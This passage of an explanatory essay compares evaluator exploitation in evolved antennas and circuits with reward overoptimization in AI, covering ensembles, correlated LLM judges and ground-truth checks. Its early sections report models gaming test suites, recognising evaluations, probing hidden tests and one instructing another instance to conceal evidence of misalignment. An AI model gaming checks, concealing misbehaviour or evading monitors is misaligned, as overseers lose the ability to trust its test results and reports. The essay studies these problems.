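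The case is borderline because the outcome resembles deception, but the process was as blind as any antenna search. The behaviour took many generations to evolve and worked only with inputs the organisms' ancestors had met. A language model, however, might recognise a kind of test it has never encountered from an artificial file name or an implausibly convenient password. Randomizing one input would not be enough to hide such a test.

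### Evaluation awareness and the question of intent

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured this kind of recognition in a joint study in September 2025. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also reported causal evidence that such awareness improved models' behaviour, which would make test results look better than behaviour in ordinary use. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no rate.

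These results may not show intent. A model's training text contains many discussions of AI tests, so when it remarks that a scenario looks like a test, it may be repeating a familiar phrase that does not affect what it does next. The rate of such remarks can also rise because a model writes out more of its reasoning, even if what it recognises has not changed. The rate can also miss awareness that the model never puts into words, and a figure from one run does not establish a trend across models.

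Models may also game a test suite because their instructions are unclear. In their loosest prompt, Zhong and colleagues told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests. These demands contradict each other on an impossible task, so a model that chose the tests was obeying half of the request. Unclear instructions don't fully explain the cheating, though, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests.

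Other results suggest that the models do represent the conflict. When GPT-5 could flag a faulty task and stop, its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, so it could identify the problem in many of the cases where it would otherwise have cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to learn about hidden tests through intermediate submissions also fit a model that represents its evaluator. Neither result shows a wish to deceive, but an optimizer only needs to represent its evaluator to search for the evaluator's errors deliberately instead of finding them by chance.

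METR found it partly reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt. It argues that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and concealment, the monitoring would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credits the company's monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would have given the model an incentive to hide its intentions.

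The same argument makes a sudden, sharp drop in misbehaviour in a later model harder to interpret. The cause might be better training, or training might have favoured models that evade the monitors, much as Ofria's test favoured organisms that halted. METR says such a drop could make it more concerned. The incidents that OpenAI shared with it already included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR considers it impossible to settle the question with a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

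## Ground-truth checks and independent evaluators

An engineer who doubts an antenna's computed gain can build the antenna and measure it. Linden did this five times and found the NEC2 simulator roughly right. Nobody can check most language model answers this way, because no instrument measures whether an answer is good for the person who reads it. This difference is the main reason to doubt that the engineering record is a precedent for AI. If engineers could always catch an exploited solver by building the design, their problem was much milder than the one AI developers face.

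### What makes a check useful

A measurement in a test chamber has four properties that help against evaluator exploitation.

- It is cheap enough to repeat for several designs, though not for every candidate in a search.
- It is repeatable. Linden's comparison of two Yagis had an uncertainty of about 0.3 decibels, so a false gain of several decibels would have stood out.
- It is indifferent to appearance. The receiver registers the strength of the signal, however odd the antenna looks.
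- It is independent of the solver. The chamber contains real wires, so the thin-wire approximation can't affect the reading.

Independence matters most, because a check that shares the evaluator's errors will confirm them.

Human ratings are too expensive to collect in large numbers. Gao and colleagues explain that they wanted to detect small differences and that a curve needs many measurements. If people prefer an optimized model's answers 52% of the time, telling that apart from 50% takes about 2,500 comparisons, and a curve with ten points takes 25,000. Annotators also often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between them at 60% to 75%. Raters can also be swayed by appearance, like the crowdworkers who tended to prefer longer answers. Asking them again can expose a reward model's wrong predictions,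 but not the biases it learned from them.

Scoring answers with a gold reward model takes little compute. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with a proxy and a gold model in about 700 GPU hours, or 0.2 seconds per answer. The gold model also gives the same answer the same score every time. However, it may not be independent of the proxy. Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not carry over to real raters, and their gold and proxy models all started from GPT-3 models. If both models overrate the same answers, the gold score will fall later than human approval would.

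Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found signs that an independent evaluator reveals overoptimization more clearly. They trained language models against reward models fitted to human preferences, then graded the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. The decline in quality was more visible in PaLM 2's grades.

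Code tests take seconds, usually give the same result each time and are unaffected by style. But a model can write code to suit the particular tests, which is why hiding them helped so much in the experiments on impossible tasks. Tests are also less independent when the same model writes both them and the program, because one misreading of the specification can cause errors in both.

Formal proof checking is the closest equivalent to testing an antenna in a chamber. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step by fixed rules, so a confident tone can't get a wrong proof accepted. But the translation of the claim into the checker's language can still be wrong. The statement "there is a number x for which 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean defines division by zero as zero, so it accepts a proof that chooses x = 0. A better checker wouldn't fix this, because the specification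 omits the condition that x is not zero.

| Check | Cost per candidate | Repeatable | Indifferent to appearance | Independent of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | Microseconds to months | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Human ratings | Minutes of a person's time | Poorly | No | Partly |
| Gold reward model | A fraction of a second | Yes | No | Often not |
| Code tests | Usually seconds | Mostly | Yes, but code can be fitted to known tests | If someone else wrote them |
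| Formal proof | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the statement |

### Building the top few

A check can be useful even if it is too expensive to run on every candidate. In Example B, where one design in 1,000 is faulty, a search of 10,000 candidates picks a faulty one 83% of the time. The team could build the five highest scorers instead of trusting the top one.

1. The best of the ordinary designs scores about 4.3 on average.
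2. A faulty design has about an 18% chance of scoring higher than that.
3. The search contains about ten faulty designs, so on average 1.8 of them outrank the best ordinary one.
4. The number varies between searches roughly as a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The chance that five or more outrank it is about 3%.

The team therefore finds at least one sound design about 97% of the time. If it keeps the design that measures best of the five, the average true quality is about 3.4, compared with −3.4 if it builds none, so the five measurements undo nearly all the harm.

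The table extends the calculation to other sizes of search.

| Candidates | Faulty designs above the best ordinary one, on average | Builds for about a 97% chance of a sound design |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 | about 175 |

The number of builds eventually grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates searched. A team that works down the ranking and stops at the first sound design needs fewer builds on average, but still about 17 at 100,000 candidates and 150 at a million. The extra work brings only a small gain, as the best ordinary design's average true quality rises from 3.4 at 10,000 candidates to 3.9 at 100,000 and 4.3 at a million. How far to search should therefore depend on how long each check takes. Half a unit of quality may justify 25 builds that take an afternoon each, but if each takes a year, the team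 should have stopped searching much earlier.

The same method works for best-of-n sampling. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 100 working years to read the 12.5 million answers that Coste and colleagues scored, but only about 83 hours to read the top five for each of the 1,000 prompts.

The calculation assumes that the check always recognizes a faulty design, which may not hold in practice. Recognizing one is easy when the true qualities are −5 and 3, but two answers may differ far less, and a rater might then choose the better one only 70% of the time. A majority of nine such raters would be right 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but adding raters doesn't correct a bias they share.

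Building and testing several finalists is more informative when the designs were drawn separately. After many generations of evolution, the top five may be near copies of one faulty ancestor, so the team would learn little more from building all five than from building one. Choosing finalists from different family lines would help. Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way because it leaves no list of finalists. The reward model's errors have already changed the language model, and rejecting a few answers doesn't reverse that change.

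### Evaluators that err together

When a ground-truth check is too expensive, a second evaluator might catch the first one's errors, and engineers often have a good candidate. NEC2 computes currents along thin wires, while another common type of solver divides the space around the antenna into small cells and computes the fields in each cell over time. The second type treats crossing wires as touching metal, so it would not repeat the error that Linden suspected in his tree antennas. It makes other errors, for instance on wires much thinner than its cells. A design that scores well in both solvers is unlikely to depend on either one's approximations. An engineer can still give both solvers the same wrong input. If the metal plate is modeled as infinite in both, neither will include the reflections from its edges.

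Suppose five evaluators score each of the 10,000 designs in Example B, and the team uses the lowest of the five scores. If the evaluators' errors are independent, a faulty design wins less than 1% of searches, because all five would have to overrate it. If the five always make the same error, the figure stays at 83%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is about 13%, which is much lower than 83% but more than ten times the figure for independent errors.

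Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, using different random seeds that changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. A gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

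With the minimum or the penalty, best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. With the plain average, the gold score still fell when the labels were noisy, because one very high score can pull up the average. In reinforcement learning, the conservative scores only reduced the decline, but adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model took a KL penalty 20 times larger, and the final result was noticeably worse.

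All five reward models came from the same pretrained model, so they may have shared the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random starting weights and samples of text. They made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. Yet two reward models with different pretraining often picked different answers as the best of 16, and did so more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reward models with the same pretraining overrated each other's choices.

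Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, when a single reward model chose the best of 64 answers, that answer beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and to 90% with one whose members did not.

Some failures persisted in every ensemble. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the training data used a list format, and people preferred those answers no more often than others. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length, and on a third they became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles understate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate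 in the same wrong direction. If so, the third premise of the argument from precedent would apply to all five evaluators at once.

Coste's team and Eisenstein's team reached different conclusions about how much ensembles help, possibly because they checked their results differently. Coste's team used a gold reward model as ground truth, but that model may overrate the same formulaic answers as the proxies. Eisenstein's team trained on human preferences and looked for specific habits in the answers.

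In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of automated judges overlap. Nine language models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the number of effective independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

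All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independence would imply. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. On three datasets, the judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, who also made errors together but less often.

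*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This fits the pretraining result, since models with more shared history made more of the same errors.

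*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automated judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including disagreement among the human raters and unwritten conventions. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore come from the human labels, which would make the judges look more correlated than they are.

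Shared errors do more damage when a judge grades a model similar to itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges systematically overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest when the judge and the model came from the same provider. The paper recommends calibrating every pair of judge and model against ground truth, which requires the data that the judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

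### Ground truth inside the search

A team can also use the trustworthy check during the search, so that a faulty design never becomes a parent. The NASA group that evolved bell-curve circuits tried this after finding that many circuits worked only in SPICE. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (*Mixtrinsic Evolution*, 2000) scored some circuits in simulation and others on the real chip within one search.

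They evolved an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both inputs are high, using 30 circuits for 30 generations. They examined two of the best last-generation circuits evolved only in software. One worked on the chip, but the one with the higher score did not. The antenna record lacks this kind of evidence, though this is only one failed circuit, and the paper does not give the failure rate over its roughly 20 software runs.

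Evolving circuits on the chip alone had the opposite fault. One circuit worked on the chip but failed in SPICE. A simulator that cannot reproduce a circuit cannot be used to predict how that circuit will behave at untested temperatures or supply voltages.

Stoica and colleagues then combined the two evaluators in two ways. In the combined method, they scored every circuit both in SPICE and on the chip and averaged the results. In the complementary method, they sent each circuit at random to one or the other with equal probability. In five runs of each method, the best six circuits of the final generation always behaved similarly in SPICE and on the chip. They call this only empirical evidence, though they give a good reason to expect it.

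The complementary method works because a family of circuits has to survive many generations, and each circuit has a one-in-two chance of being tested on the chip. Suppose a circuit works only in simulation and its offspring inherit the fault. If one circuit carries the line forward in each generation, the chance that the line avoids chip testing for ten generations is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Testing half the circuits on hardware therefore protects almost as well as testing all of them, provided that failing on the chip is bad enough to remove a circuit.

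Averaging simulator and chip scores has the same weakness as averaging scores in a reward model ensemble, because one high score can outweigh a low one. A circuit that scores 10 in simulation and 2 on the chip averages 6 and beats one that scores 5 on both. Taking the lower score would reverse the order. Coste's team found this approach useful for reward models, and the satellite antenna designers used it with their randomly altered copies.

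Stoica and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement between hardware and simulation, for example by dividing a circuit's hardware score by its software score. Early runs produced circuits that worked on the chip but not in SPICE. Reversing the ratio should produce designs that exploit the simulator. Developers could use the same idea to look for answers that a reward model scores highly but people rate poorly, and add them to its training data.

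The closest practice in AI is to collect fresh labels on the current model's answers during training and retrain the reward model on them, in the hope of keeping it accurate on the answers it scores. Gao's formula predicts a gain from this if each round is short and the coefficients stay the same.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labelling over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The best method kept all earlier comparisons and restarted from the original language model each round. At KL divergences beyond about 200, the gold score fell below zero after a single round but stayed positive with repeated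 labelling.

When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round despite fresh labels, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Gao's formula also assumes that each round continues from the last, but it assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to overoptimize each time, so their result isn't a clean test of the formula. It does suggest that new labels need to be added before the gold score starts to decline.

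In mixtrinsic evolution, a chip measurement directly determines whether a circuit survives, whereas fresh human labels only improve the reward model that scores the language model's answers during training. A bad answer loses its reward only if the retrained reward model generalizes correctly from the labelled comparisons. Fresh labels are therefore a weaker safeguard, but they are practical because people cannot rate every answer produced in reinforcement learning. A direct equivalent of mixtrinsic evolution would use a person's rating as the reward for a random share of the answers. People would then sometimes catch a pattern of answers that fools only the reward model, though the noise in individual ratings would slow training.

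### Where the truth is cheap

The effort needed for physical tests varies widely across engineering, so the antenna chamber is not representative of the whole field. For the bell-curve circuit, Stoica and colleagues estimated that a whole search would take about 5 seconds on the chip, compared with about 20 minutes in simulation on a supercomputer. The gap is larger for an analog-to-digital converter that takes 100,000 samples a second. Measuring its response takes 10 microseconds, while simulating it takes at least a second, so testing a million designs would take 10 seconds by measurement or more than 11 days by simulation. In such cases, the proxy is slower than the physical test, which removes the main reason for using it. In *Toward Evolvable Hardware Chips*, Stoica describes searching directly in hardware as faster and more accurate than using software models.

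A new chip design has to be manufactured before anyone can measure it, which usually takes months. Engineers cannot build 25 versions of a large bridge and load each until it breaks. A spacecraft part can pass every test on the ground and then meet conditions in orbit that the tests did not reproduce. Even Linden measured a one-sixth scale model of the Arecibo feed rather than the full-size antenna. Chip, bridge and spacecraft engineers depend on calculation and safety margins because, like AI developers, they can't check many candidates.

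Physical tests also have faults that a search can exploit. Thompson's circuit fitted one piece of silicon. Stoica's group found that electric charge left on a chip by one candidate can change the next one's result, and that some circuits look good in a rapid series of tests but fail when tested alone. Testing each circuit over the full range of operating conditions would help, but the group considered it practical only in simple cases because of its cost.

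AI tasks vary just as widely in how easily their results can be checked. A proof checker can verify a long proof without anyone reading it. Exact arithmetic can confirm the score of a step function that AlphaEvolve proposes, and hidden tests can catch many wrong programs. For these tasks, a developer can check many candidates, or put the check inside the search as the circuit designers did. Advice about an illness or a career is harder to check, because its effects may take years to appear and the person never learns what other advice would have done.

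Some questions have no single true answer to check against. Kohli's data include sentence pairs on which 100 annotators split almost evenly between the three labels. Treating the majority label as the truth is then a convention, and more votes would not remove the disagreement. Questions about what is good for someone are likely to divide people at least as much. Engineers have this problem less often, because two laboratories that get different values for an antenna's gain will usually look for a mistake.

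Both evolutionary design and AI therefore have mild and serious cases of evaluator exploitation. Exploitation is mild for a circuit on a programmable chip or a theorem in a proof checker, because a quick check can expose a false score. It is more serious for a spacecraft structure or medical advice, because a wrong evaluator can go unnoticed until people depend on the result.
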